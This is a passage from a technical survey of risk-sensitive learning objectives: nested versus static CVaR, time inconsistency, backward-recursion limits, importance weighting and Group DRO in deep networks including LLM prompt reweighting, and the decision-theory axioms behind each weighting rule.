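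Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, find the same divergence for a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. When α is below 0.2, each extra play lowers the nested value by the same amount, while under static CVaR extra plays raise the value of the series. They suggest that some people may be extremely cautious because they evaluate a long series one step at a time, and predict that encouraging people to view the series as a whole would make them less cautious.

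An example in their other paper shows how strong the compounding can be. A loss of 5 occurs only if four chance events happen in a row, each with a probability of 10%, so its probability is one in ten thousand. At α = 0.1, the nested calculation treats each of the four events as certain. Gagne and Dayan point out that the agent then accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid the possible loss of 5.

Under static CVaR, the best choice can depend on what has already happened. Over fifteen plays at α = 0.1, playing Safe every time gives 30, playing Risky every time has a CVaR of 26.1, and no other sequence fixed in advance beats 30. The agent can raise the CVaR to 30.7 by playing Risky once, then Safe for the rest if it won and Risky for the rest if it lost. If it wins the first play, its total is 32. If it loses, its total is still at least 32 about 85% of the time, because it can lose 10 once more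 and finish with 32. A policy that depends only on the current gamble cannot follow this plan, because the gamble and its probabilities are the same on every play.

### When nested risk is the milder one

Nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR at the same α. Suppose a journey has ten steps, each with a 1% chance of an accident that ends it. Completing the journey is worth 1 and an accident is worth 0. At α = 0.1, the nested adversary raises the chance of an accident to 10% per step, so the journey fails with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. Under static CVaR, the adversary can multiply the journey's total accident probability by ten, from 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 0.0956, to 0.96. The journey is therefore worth 0.35 under nested CVaR and 0.04 under static CVaR. An agent that could take a certain 0.2 instead would still choose the journey if it maximized nested CVaR, but not if it maximized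 static CVaR.

The nested adversary gains little from its fresh budgets here because only one accident can occur. When it makes an early accident more likely, it makes later steps less likely to be reached, so later accidents get less weight. The static adversary plans for the whole journey, and the accident probability it assigns rises from 10% on the first step to 68% on the last. With eleven or more steps, the true probability of an accident during the journey exceeds 10%, and an accident becomes certain in the static calculation.

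Gagne and Dayan analyze chains like this as a form of discounting. If the chance of surviving each step is γ, nested CVaR replaces it with

γ′ = 1 − (1 − γ)/α

as long as α exceeds 1 − γ. With a 5% hazard and α = 0.1, each step halves the value of the final reward. The discount is the same at every step, whereas under static CVaR it becomes steeper as the agent survives.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

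Suppose an agent receives 50 with probability 0.9 and otherwise faces the test gamble. At α = 0.1, the branch with the gamble is exactly the worst tenth of outcomes, so the CVaR of the whole situation is the mean of that branch. That mean is 3.3 for Risky and 2 for Safe, so the agent plans to take Risky. But if it reaches the gamble and recalculates CVaR at α = 0.1, Risky is worth −3 and Safe is worth 2, so it takes Safe. This reversal is called time inconsistency. The agent drops the plan that was best by its own measure, even though nothing unexpected has happened. As a result, its CVaR measured from the start is 2 instead of 3.3. Decision theorists have also argued that others can exploit an agent that reverses itself this way.

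The reversal also occurs with repeated plays. An agent that considers only two plans for the remaining plays, always choosing Risky or always choosing Safe, would start a series of a hundred by planning to choose Risky throughout. It would then switch to Safe when 23 plays were left.

A policy trained with weights on whole episodes takes Risky when it reaches the gamble, without recalculating anything, because training on the worst episodes favored that choice. An observer who saw only that choice would conclude that the policy was risk-neutral.

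Gagne and Dayan distinguish three ways to use CVaR over several steps:

- Fixed CVaR applies the same α afresh in each state to the full distribution of what is still to come. It leads to time inconsistency.
- Precommitted CVaR judges every later choice by its effect on the CVaR at the start, so it is static CVaR with the plan carried through.
- Nested CVaR applies the same α at each step to values that are already CVaRs.

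With α = 1 all three reduce to the mean, and as α approaches zero all three approach the worst case.

In their simulated grid, an agent starts at the top left, gains 3 by leaving on the right, loses 2 by leaving on the left and loses 15 by falling off the bottom. Moves right are twice as likely as moves left to slip downward. At α = 0.18, the nested agent leaves on the left at once. The fixed agent heads right but turns back if it slips to a lower row. The precommitted agent keeps heading right even from the bottom row, although an agent that started there with the same α would turn back.

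Bad luck thus makes the precommitted agent bolder, because the bad outcomes it has already suffered belong to the tail it planned for. Good luck makes it more cautious. In a second grid, with lava along the bottom, Gagne and Dayan found that the precommitted agent took a risky route at first, then kept farther from the lava after surviving. Gamblers, by contrast, often take more risks with money they have just won.

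Which form people use is unknown. The earlier analysis of 792 people assumed fixed CVaR, but Gagne and Dayan report that the other two forms give equivalent results on the same data. The task has only two stages, too few to distinguish the three forms.

Many distributional learners use the fixed form. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that these methods learn a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

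### Which objectives ordinary backward recursion can optimize

The standard way to plan over several steps is to work backward, finding the best action in each state at the last step, then using the resulting values to choose actions one step earlier, and so on. Q-learning approximates this recursion from samples. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) ask which measures of the total reward this procedure can optimize in every problem, even if the planner keeps the full distribution of returns at each step.

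For a finite number of steps without discounting, their answer is the mean and the entropic risk measure with a parameter of either sign. They prove that, among measures that change continuously with the distribution, the only others that work are those that rank all gambles in the same order as one of these.

The proof rests on two requirements. The first, independence, is that if one gamble is better than another, mixing both with a third in the same proportion must not reverse their order. Otherwise, the best action in one state could depend on what happens in states the agent never reached. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a continuous measure that satisfies independence ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The second requirement, translation, is that adding the same amount to both gambles must not reverse their order. Otherwise, the best action could depend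 on rewards already received. Only linear and exponential utility functions satisfy this second requirement.

CVaR violates independence, as the example with the payoff of 50 shows. At α = 0.1, Safe is better than Risky when the two are compared on their own, but worse when each is received with probability 0.1 and a payoff of 50 is received otherwise.

The entropic measure avoids reversals because its nested and static forms are the same. Its value for a series of independent plays is the sum of the values of the individual plays. At β = 0.2, one play of Risky is worth 1.14 and a hundred plays are worth 114, compared with 200 for Safe. An entropic maximizer that rejects one play therefore rejects a hundred, as a nested CVaR maximizer does. The drawback of this consistency is that the entropic measure ignores how risk averages out over many plays, which is why static CVaR accepts the series.

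With discounting, the risk parameter changes from step to step. A return that begins at step h is multiplied by γ^h in the total, so the planner must use βγ^h as its risk parameter there. Marthe and colleagues note that backward recursion still works with this adjustment, but the best action then depends on the time as well as the state. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) describes research on the discounted case as relatively limited and mentions no earlier table-based algorithm for learning the best time-independent policy.

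The theorem is about choosing actions. A learner can still estimate the CVaR of a fixed policy from an approximate return distribution. Marthe and colleagues bound the error of this estimate by H²D/(2αN), where H is the number of steps, D is the range of rewards in one step, and N is the number of stored quantiles. In their test on a chain of 70 steps, the error also grew with the square of the number of steps, but it was several times smaller than the bound.

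### Carrying the accumulated reward

In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed how to optimize static CVaR with backward recursion by adding the reward received so far to the state. For a fixed threshold t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the planner maximizes the expected value of min(R, t), as in return capping. This objective is an expected utility, so it satisfies independence.

This utility fails the translation requirement, so the planner must keep track of the accumulated reward. With t = 2, Safe has a utility of 2 and Risky has 1.4, so Safe is better. If the agent has already lost 5, the totals are −3 for Safe and −1 or −15 for Risky. All of these are below the threshold, so only the mean matters, and Risky is better because its mean is −1.7, compared with −3 for Safe. Once the state includes the accumulated reward, the recursion can choose a different action in each case.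 A final search over t then gives the best CVaR.

In the fifteen-play plan, the threshold is 32. Safe is certain to reach it after a win, but would end at 18 after a loss, so the agent then needs Risky to have any chance of reaching 32. In the example with the 50, with a threshold of 4, the expected shortfall at the gamble is 0.7 for Risky and 2 for Safe. An agent that keeps this threshold takes Risky as planned. The reversal occurs only if the agent calculates a new threshold when it reaches the gamble.

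Muni and colleagues identify two practical defects in the original recursion. Learning is slow because all the feedback arrives at the end of the episode. And if the learner searches among bounded value functions, as a program with a finite table would, the recursion converges to a useless solution that is zero everywhere.

Their remedy is to reward each step for how much it reduces the remaining shortfall. If k is the total reward before a step and r is the reward at that step, the new reward, without discounting, is

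max(0, t − k) − max(0, t − k − r)

These rewards add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one, so the objective is unchanged. Without discounting, they match the step-by-step rewards in return capping, but Muni and colleagues don't need to know the right cap in advance because they learn values for a grid of thresholds and select the best threshold for any α afterwards. Every observed transition can update the values for all thresholds at once, because the new shortfall can be calculated from the old one.

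The Q-learning version provably converges if the learner keeps trying every action and shrinks its step sizes in the usual way. The grid introduces an error in CVaR of at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α), where Δ is the distance between neighboring thresholds. At γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, this bound is 190Δ, so the grid must be fine. In a test with 5,000 thresholds, a simulated robot crossed a small map with a penalty of 1 for each move and 10 for entering a crater. As α decreased, the robot switched to a longer route with fewer crater entries, and at small α its CVaR was better than a risk-neutral policy's. The method has so far been tested only with tables, not neural networks.

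Muni and colleagues also describe other recent approaches. A 2026 method by Kim and Min learns one function for the value in the tail and another for the probability of being in it, but works only for episodes of limited length. A 2026 method by Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz keeps whole return distributions and, like the original recursion, gives feedback only at the end. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) leaves open whether its approach can optimize any objective other than an expected utility when episodes have no length limit and rewards are discounted. This question doesn't affect static CVaR, which reduces to an expected utility for each threshold.

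### Carrying the remaining tail level

Chow and colleagues instead add the tail level to the state, as a measure of the adversary's remaining budget. The tail level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the accumulated reward can take any value. When the adversary multiplies the probability of moving to a state by ξ, the level there becomes α × ξ. In the example with the 50, the adversary uses its whole factor of ten to make the gamble certain, so the level rises from 0.1 to 1. The agent should act there as if it were risk-neutral, which again means choosing Risky.

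For a fixed policy, the resulting recursion is correct:

CVaR_α = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}

Each CVaR on the right is that of the return from s′ onward, including the reward for reaching s′. No ξ(s′) may exceed 1/α, and the products p(s′)ξ(s′) must add up to 1. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues chose the best action separately for each state and level. They concluded that this gives the optimal policy for every starting α in a single calculation, and many later papers adopted the method.

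*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can fail no matter how finely the planner divides the levels. In the paper's counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The second state pays 10.

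If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of outcomes is all zeros and the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half contains −50 with weight 0.4 and 10 with weight 0.6, so the CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion returns 4.

The error arises because the recursion lets the agent choose its action after it knows the adversary's weight on the first state. This weight determines the tail level there. A real agent must choose first, and the adversary then picks the weight that gives that action its lowest value, which is 1 for the certain 0 and 0.4 for the gamble. In the recursion, the adversary's best choice is a weight of 0.6, where both actions give 4. Because they tie, the planner may select the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

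Bäuerle and Ott's method does not have this problem, because the planner maximizes over both the threshold and the policy, and the order of two maximizations does not matter. For the same reason, Hau and colleagues could prove that a recursion on tail levels is correct for VaR. Gagne and Dayan calculated the precommitted routes using a method based on Chow and colleagues' algorithm, two years before the error became known, so those routes may not be exactly optimal.

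Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to how the recursion evaluates policies. When a policy's actions depend on the tail level, the recursion gives it a value at or above its true CVaR, so a planner that picks the policy with the highest value may pick one that is overestimated. They also construct a problem in which no single policy based on the state and the tail level is optimal for every starting α. No algorithm of this type can solve it, so they recommend training for a particular risk level. Muni and colleagues' method can cover all levels in one run because its table holds a separate policy for each starting threshold.

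### Ranking steps across the whole run

A trainer can also pool the rewards from all steps, regardless of state, and give extra weight to the worst. In a system that runs indefinitely, this leads to the objective studied in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which is the CVaR of the cost of a single period once the system reaches a steady state. It differs from static CVaR because it ignores how costs add up, and from nested CVaR because it ranks periods across all states.

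Long-run CVaR cannot distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters of them, as Wang and colleagues note. Two machines that each break down on 1% of days have the same long-run CVaR, even if one fails on scattered days and the other for ten days in a row. A factory that can cover one lost day but not ten would need static CVaR over a suitable period. Wang and colleagues' algorithm learns from one continuous run, using a running quantile estimate, a table of values and a policy that changes gradually. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, it came closer to the optimal CVaR on average than an earlier method. The convergence guarantee for the policy is only local, since it requires the policy to come close enough to a good solution late in training.

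## Weighting tasks, groups and prompts, and when it changes nothing

Trainers often weight inputs instead of outcomes. They may train a language model more on hard prompts, or an image classifier more on a rare kind of picture. This between-group reweighting can change which tasks the learner does well, but it can't make the learner risk-averse within a task.

### Separate tasks, competing tasks and perfect fits

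If the learner can solve each task separately, positive weights do not change the best solution. Suppose one task is the test gamble and another is a choice between a certain 1 and a certain 0. A learner that maximizes the weighted sum of the two mean payoffs chooses Risky in the test gamble and the certain 1 in the other task, whether the test gamble counts once or a thousand times.

Weights matter when a model lacks the capacity to do well on every task at once. Suppose a model must use a single number θ for two groups. The majority, with 90% of the data, has a loss of θ², and the minority has a loss of (1 − θ)². Ordinary training gives θ = 0.1, with losses of 0.01 and 0.81. Equal weights on the groups give θ = 0.5 and a loss of 0.25 for each, but the average loss over the data rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The weights determine how much the majority's loss rises in exchange for a lower minority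 loss. This tradeoff doesn't involve chance, because θ and the group determine each loss exactly.

Even an objective that depends only on the mean of the worst-off group is risk-neutral within each group. If two groups of users each face the test gamble, Risky has a mean of 3.3 for both and Safe has a mean of 2, so Risky scores higher on this objective. The objective is risk-averse only for someone who doesn't yet know which group they will be in.

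A model with more parameters than training examples can often fit every example exactly, and weighting the examples may then affect only the path of learning. For example, a linear model with three parameters might be trained on two examples, one with input (1, 0, 1) and target 1, and the other with input (0, 1, 1) and target 2. Infinitely many parameter settings fit both, but gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero with small enough steps, ends at (0, 1, 1) for any fixed positive example weights. This is because every update adds multiples of the two inputs to the parameters, and (0, 1, 1) is the only exact fit that such updates can reach.

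The weights do change how fast the model learns. After one step at a learning rate of 0.5, the model's prediction for B is 1.25 with equal weights and 0.65 with 90% of the weight on A. With the uneven weights, training takes nearly four times as many steps to get equally close to the final answer. But if B's weight is exactly zero, the model never learns from B. It settles at (0.5, 0, 0.5) and predicts 0.5 for B.

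A value learner facing the test gamble can't fit its data this way, because no single estimate matches both −10 and 4. So extra weight on the −10 lowers Risky's value no matter how large the network is. A network could avoid this only by memorizing each outcome separately, which would require every stored transition to have a distinct state.

### Why CVaR adds nothing to an error count

Classification is a common use of CVaR training, and there the choice of loss can make CVaR redundant. Under the 0–1 loss, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction e of the examples, its worst fraction α contains as many of those errors as fit:

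CVaR_α = min(1, e/α)

This expression never falls as e rises, so a classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Boosted CVaR Classification* for deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input. If some available classifier has an error rate below α, the two objectives select the same classifiers. Otherwise every classifier has a CVaR of 1, so all of them are trivially optimal, as *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) notes.

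The argument extends to every distortion risk measure because, with only two possible losses, the measure equals the total weight it puts on the worst fraction e of ranks, which can't fall as e grows. The argument does not extend to losses with more than two values, such as the logarithmic loss, under which CVaR was lower for the 50–50 classifier than for the accurate one.

Zhai and colleagues avoid the result by randomizing. Suppose five classifiers are each 90% accurate and no two of them fail on the same example. A system that picks one at random for each prediction is also 90% accurate, but its expected loss is at most 0.2 on any example. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore 0.2, whereas each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1.

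The gain depends on averaging over the random pick before ranking the examples. If we rank individual predictions instead, a tenth of them are still wrong and the CVaR is 1 again. Randomizing spreads errors more evenly across examples without reducing the overall error rate. Zhai and colleagues found that ensembles built this way had a much lower CVaR than ordinarily trained models at small α on four data sets, partly by giving up some performance on the majority. They also warn that users could exploit such a system, for example by resubmitting a credit application until a lenient model approves it.

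Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a similar result for a wider class of adversaries. These adversaries may reweight examples in any way that keeps the new distribution within a set distance of the old one, measured by KL divergence or a related quantity. Under the 0–1 loss, the worst-case error and the ordinary error rank classifiers identically whenever the worst-case error is below 1.

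In practice, trainers use a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss. Hu and colleagues show that any point where adversarial training can settle is also one where ordinary training can settle with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but doesn't in general reduce its errors when the data change. In regression, however, the same loss usually applies in training and in use, so the user wants protection against large squared errors. For classification, Hu and colleagues recommend restricting the adversary to plausible shifts instead of letting it reweight each example independently.

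### Weights that wear off during training

In large networks, importance weights can lose influence even when the loss is smooth. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, with 5,000 photographs of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relationship between the weights and that number.

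Changing the weights made little difference by the end of training. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. Each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine runs, which is steadier than a single run, so the comparison is not quite even.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a classifier must separate a negative example at −1 from a positive one at 3, using the score a(x − c), where c is the threshold and a is the slope. The usual logistic loss falls roughly exponentially as an example moves away from the threshold on the correct side. If the positive example has k times the weight of the negative one, the two pulls on the threshold balance at about

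c = 1 − log(k)/(2a)

With k = 256, the threshold is about 0.55 below the midpoint when a = 5, and 0.055 below it when a = 50. Once the classifier separates the examples, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so the slope a keeps growing and the threshold approaches the midpoint. In general, a linear classifier approaches the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples, and that boundary depends only on where the examples are. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops this explanation formally.

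The explanation fits what Byrd and Lipton found about regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its data. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of the weights, since it stops *a* from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit *a*, and it restored none of the effect. Deleting examples from one class did change the final predictions, and giving the remaining examples more weight did not reverse the change.

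The effect can take a long time to disappear. In a linear model, *a* grows only logarithmically with training time. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to lose their influence. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so the weights would still matter when training ended.

The broadest theorem is in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022). ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss. The theorem lets the weights change at every step, so it covers adversarial methods as well as fixed weights. When a linear model has more parameters than examples and is trained with squared loss on linearly independent inputs, all such methods end at the same parameters if the training error goes to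 zero. The error does go to zero if the steps are small and every weight approaches a positive limit.

The result extends to very wide neural networks, where the difference between weighted and unweighted predictions shrinks as the width grows. A penalty on parameter changes helps only if it noticeably worsens the fit, because if the training error still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, three training methods reached the same parameters as each other when there was no penalty or a weak one. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, they reached different parameters and no longer fitted the data exactly.

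These theorems assume training without early stopping, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that very wide networks may not behave like those in common use. Recent work mostly supports the pattern, with exceptions. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reproduces the early effect in a simplified model of training. A small course project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that weights affected an image classifier early in training and that a parameter penalty restored some of their influence. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) considers retraining only a network's last layer when that layer has too few parameters to fit every example. Fitting some examples better then means fitting others worse, so the choice of weights matters again.

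### Group DRO

Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, trains a model for the worst case over a set of possible data distributions. In Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the set contains every mixture of groups that the trainer has labeled in advance. The worst mixture puts all its weight on one group, so the objective is

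min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g. After each example, the trainer multiplies the weight of that example's group by an exponential function of the loss and rescales all the group weights to sum to one. The model then takes a step scaled by the new weight.

The tests used datasets where a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a small group. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

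| Data set | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After full training, both methods classified nearly every training example correctly, even in the worst group, so Group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it gave no benefit here, although their figures include a 17-point gain on Waterbirds. With early stopping, the model could no longer fit every group, and the choice of objective determined which groups it fitted. Group DRO then had much better worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy was one to three points lower.

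A parameter penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual had a similar effect on the two image tasks. It raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

After tuning, fixed weights that give each group equal importance did nearly as well as Group DRO on the image tasks. On MultiNLI they reached only 64.8%, against 77.7% for Group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training, apparently because they overemphasized the rarest group. Sagawa and colleagues also construct a non-convex problem in which no fixed weights lead to the best worst-group solution. The loss curves have separate low points, and any fixed weighting leads to one that suits a single group instead of the compromise between them.

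The gains may not carry over to harder problems. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on more realistic tasks in which robust methods rarely beat ordinary training, even with early stopping. Researchers still use Group DRO, however. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) adapts it and related methods to reduce social bias when fine-tuning BERT models, grouping sentences by the demographics they mention.

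### Reweighting prompts by difficulty

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, January 2026) applies Group DRO to language models learning mathematics. Its method, Prompt-GDRO, groups prompts into ten bins by pass@8, the recent rate at which at least one of eight attempts was correct, and moves prompts between bins as the model improves.

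Each bin b has a score S_b, which the trainer updates from the average loss ℓ_b of its prompts:

S_b ← 0.88 S_b + 0.12 ℓ_b

The bin's weight is exp(0.65 S_b), up to a maximum of 15. The trainer also adjusts for how common each bin is, so that common bins don't dominate rare ones. It then multiplies each response's advantage by the weight of its prompt's bin. If the bins were fixed, this would approximately minimize a tilted loss over bins, a soft version of the worst-bin objective. The preference for higher-scoring bins is mild, since a score higher by 1 multiplies the weight by only 1.9.

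A separate method, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many responses the model generates for each prompt instead of changing the bin weights. The number ranges from 2 to 12 and averages 4. Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 14,100 problems and compared both methods with GRPO, which used four responses per prompt and equal weights. The table gives pass@8 on the test benchmarks at the best checkpoint of each run.

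| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These results are stronger evidence about curriculum (what to train on and when) than about risk. Prompt-GDRO applies the same factor to good and bad responses to a prompt, so it does not make the model more averse to an unlucky response. Pass@8 does not measure caution either, because a model needs only one success in eight attempts to pass. Panaganti and colleagues list risk avoidance as future work.

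The method also does little for prompts the model never solves. If every response to a prompt fails, all of GRPO's advantages are zero and no weight can change the update. A high loss also does not necessarily identify a hard prompt. Advantages average to zero within each prompt, so the loss of a fresh batch, as the paper defines it, is only a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The loss moves above or below that penalty only as the policy changes during the update.

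Late in training, the weights favored bins 6 to 8, which held prompts the model already solved fairly often (pass@8 between 60% and 90%). Panaganti and colleagues call this the "reasoning frontier." As further evidence, they report that early in training the average bin under the weights was higher than the average bin in the data, and that the gap then narrowed. But equal weights on all ten bins would produce the same pattern, because most prompts start in the low bins and move up.

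Rollout-GDRO's similar gains also support the curriculum explanation, because the method is meant to reduce noise where extra attempts are most informative. A model that solves a prompt 10% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in four attempts and a 72% chance in twelve, so extra attempts give it more to learn from. The experiments don't include other curriculum methods, so they don't show that the weights need to be chosen adversarially.

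Performance-based bins also make the worst-group objective hard to interpret. The lowest bin is defined as the prompts with an estimated pass@8 below 10%. A prompt leaves the bin once its estimate rises above that threshold, so the bin's success rate stays low however capable the model becomes. The most direct evidence of a worst-group benefit is a small study on the MATH benchmark, where the worst group's rate of correct first answers was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of Group DRO and 39.6% with Panaganti and colleagues' version.

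## The axioms of choice that each weighting rule keeps or breaks

Reweighting changes which gambles a learner prefers when it changes the relative frequency of an action's outcomes. Decision theorists judge preferences by axioms, general conditions a sensible chooser should meet. Most of the weighting rules correspond to established theories of choice, which differ mainly in whether they keep the independence axiom.

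### Expected utility and the Allais choices

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from four axioms. Completeness requires that the chooser can compare any two gambles. Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Continuity requires that if Y lies between X and Z in value, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Independence requires that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

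We can see how these axioms lead to expected utility by considering gambles with payoffs between −10 and 4. By continuity, each payoff x is as good as a lottery that pays 4 with some probability u(x) and −10 otherwise. Independence lets us replace every payoff in a gamble with its equivalent lottery. This leaves a single lottery between 4 and −10, in which the probability of 4 is the average of u(x), or the gamble's expected utility.

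Nearly all theories of choice also accept stochastic dominance, the axiom that a chooser should never prefer a dominated gamble. One gamble dominates another if its payoff is at least as high at every rank and higher at some.

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that test the independence axiom, one between A and B and one between C and D.

| Gamble | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 million | Chance of 5 million |
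|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. A and B share an 89% chance of 1 million, and replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. Under the independence axiom, this replacement cannot reverse a preference. If the first million has a utility of 1 and the next four million add Δ, expected-utility maximizers choose A and C when Δ is below 0.1, and B and D when it is above. No value of Δ makes them strictly prefer both A to B and D to C.

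### What each rule puts in place of independence

A trainer who multiplies gradients by a weight based on the size of the loss maximizes an expected utility, so independence holds. With exponential weights, for example, the learner chooses A and C if β is above about 2.4 per million, and B and D if β is lower.

Rank weights belong to a different theory, set out in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987), which requires independence when gambles' payments are mixed instead of their probabilities. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) states this dual independence axiom in terms of quantiles. If one gamble is at least as good as another, averaging each with the same third gamble, quantile by quantile, must preserve their order.

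This means an extra reward can't change a learner's choice if the reward rises and falls with the payoffs the learner already faces. At α = 0.1, Safe has a CVaR of 2 and Risky has a CVaR of −3. Suppose the learner receives half of its chosen option's payoff plus half of a bonus. If the bonus is 0 when Risky would pay −10 and 10 otherwise, the CVaR is 3.5 with Safe and 1 with Risky, so the learner still chooses Safe. If the bonus is instead 14 when Risky would pay −10 and 0 otherwise, it insures against Risky's loss. Risky then gives a certain 2, while Safe's CVaR is 1, so the learner switches to Risky.

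Yaari's theory applies weights to payoffs. John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, published in 1982, applies the same kind of weights to utilities, so a chooser can be cautious both because each extra unit of money adds less utility and because worse-ranked outcomes get more weight. Most axiom systems for rank-dependent utility refer explicitly to the ranking of outcomes. *Dual Betweenness* calls this unsatisfactory and derives a generalization of Yaari's theory from axioms that don't mention the ranking.

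CVaR produces half of the Allais pattern. At α = 0.1, B is worth 0.9 million and A is worth 1 million, so the learner chooses A. The learner is indifferent between C and D because the worst tenth of each contains no prize, which makes both worth zero. A blend of 10% mean and 90% CVaR produces the full pattern, with values of 1 million for A, 0.949 million for B, 0.011 million for C and 0.05 million for D. Weighting each outcome in the worst 1% more than 40 times as heavily as the others also produces the full pattern.

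When a learner weights each payoff by a function of its size and normalizes the weights, it maximizes a special case of the weighted utility that Soo Hong Chew introduced in 1983. Chew replaced the independence axiom with one that lets the mixing proportions differ. Suppose X and Y are equally good. Then for each proportion of X in a mixture with a third gamble, there is a proportion of Y that makes an equally good mixture with that gamble, and this proportion of Y is the same for every third gamble.

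Suppose each −10 counts 19 times. Risky then has the same value as a certain −3, but Risky has a total weight of 1.9 and the certain payoff has a weight of 1. An even mixture of Risky and a certain 4 is worth −0.59. For a mixture of the certain −3 and the certain 4 to be worth the same, the −3 needs a share of 65.5%, or odds of 1.9 to 1. This breaks independence, which would require a share of 50%. A gamble with a rare disaster therefore has more influence on a mixture than a certain payoff of the same value does.

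A learner that gives every payoff of 0 more than 40 times the weight of other payoffs shows the Allais pattern, choosing A over B and D over C. Exponential payoff weights can produce the reverse: when β is between about 0.39 and 0.74 per million, the learner chooses B over A and C over D. These weights can also violate dominance, because raising a prize can lower the learner's estimate of the gamble's value.

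A learning rule that takes larger steps after negative errors matches the theory in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion* (Gul, 1991), with payoffs as utilities. Gul's theory adds one parameter to expected utility and explains the choices in the Allais paradox by positive values of that parameter. In the learning rule, the parameter is k − 1, where k is the ratio of the weight on negative errors to the weight on positive ones. Gul's theory defines a gamble's value only implicitly, as the point where disappointment and elation balance, but *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva) shows how to write it explicitly using the same utility function and parameter.

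This learner also switches from B to A at k = 40. At an estimate of 1 million, B's average surplus is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and its average shortfall is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the two balance when the shortfall gets 40 times the weight. The learner prefers D to C at every k above 1.

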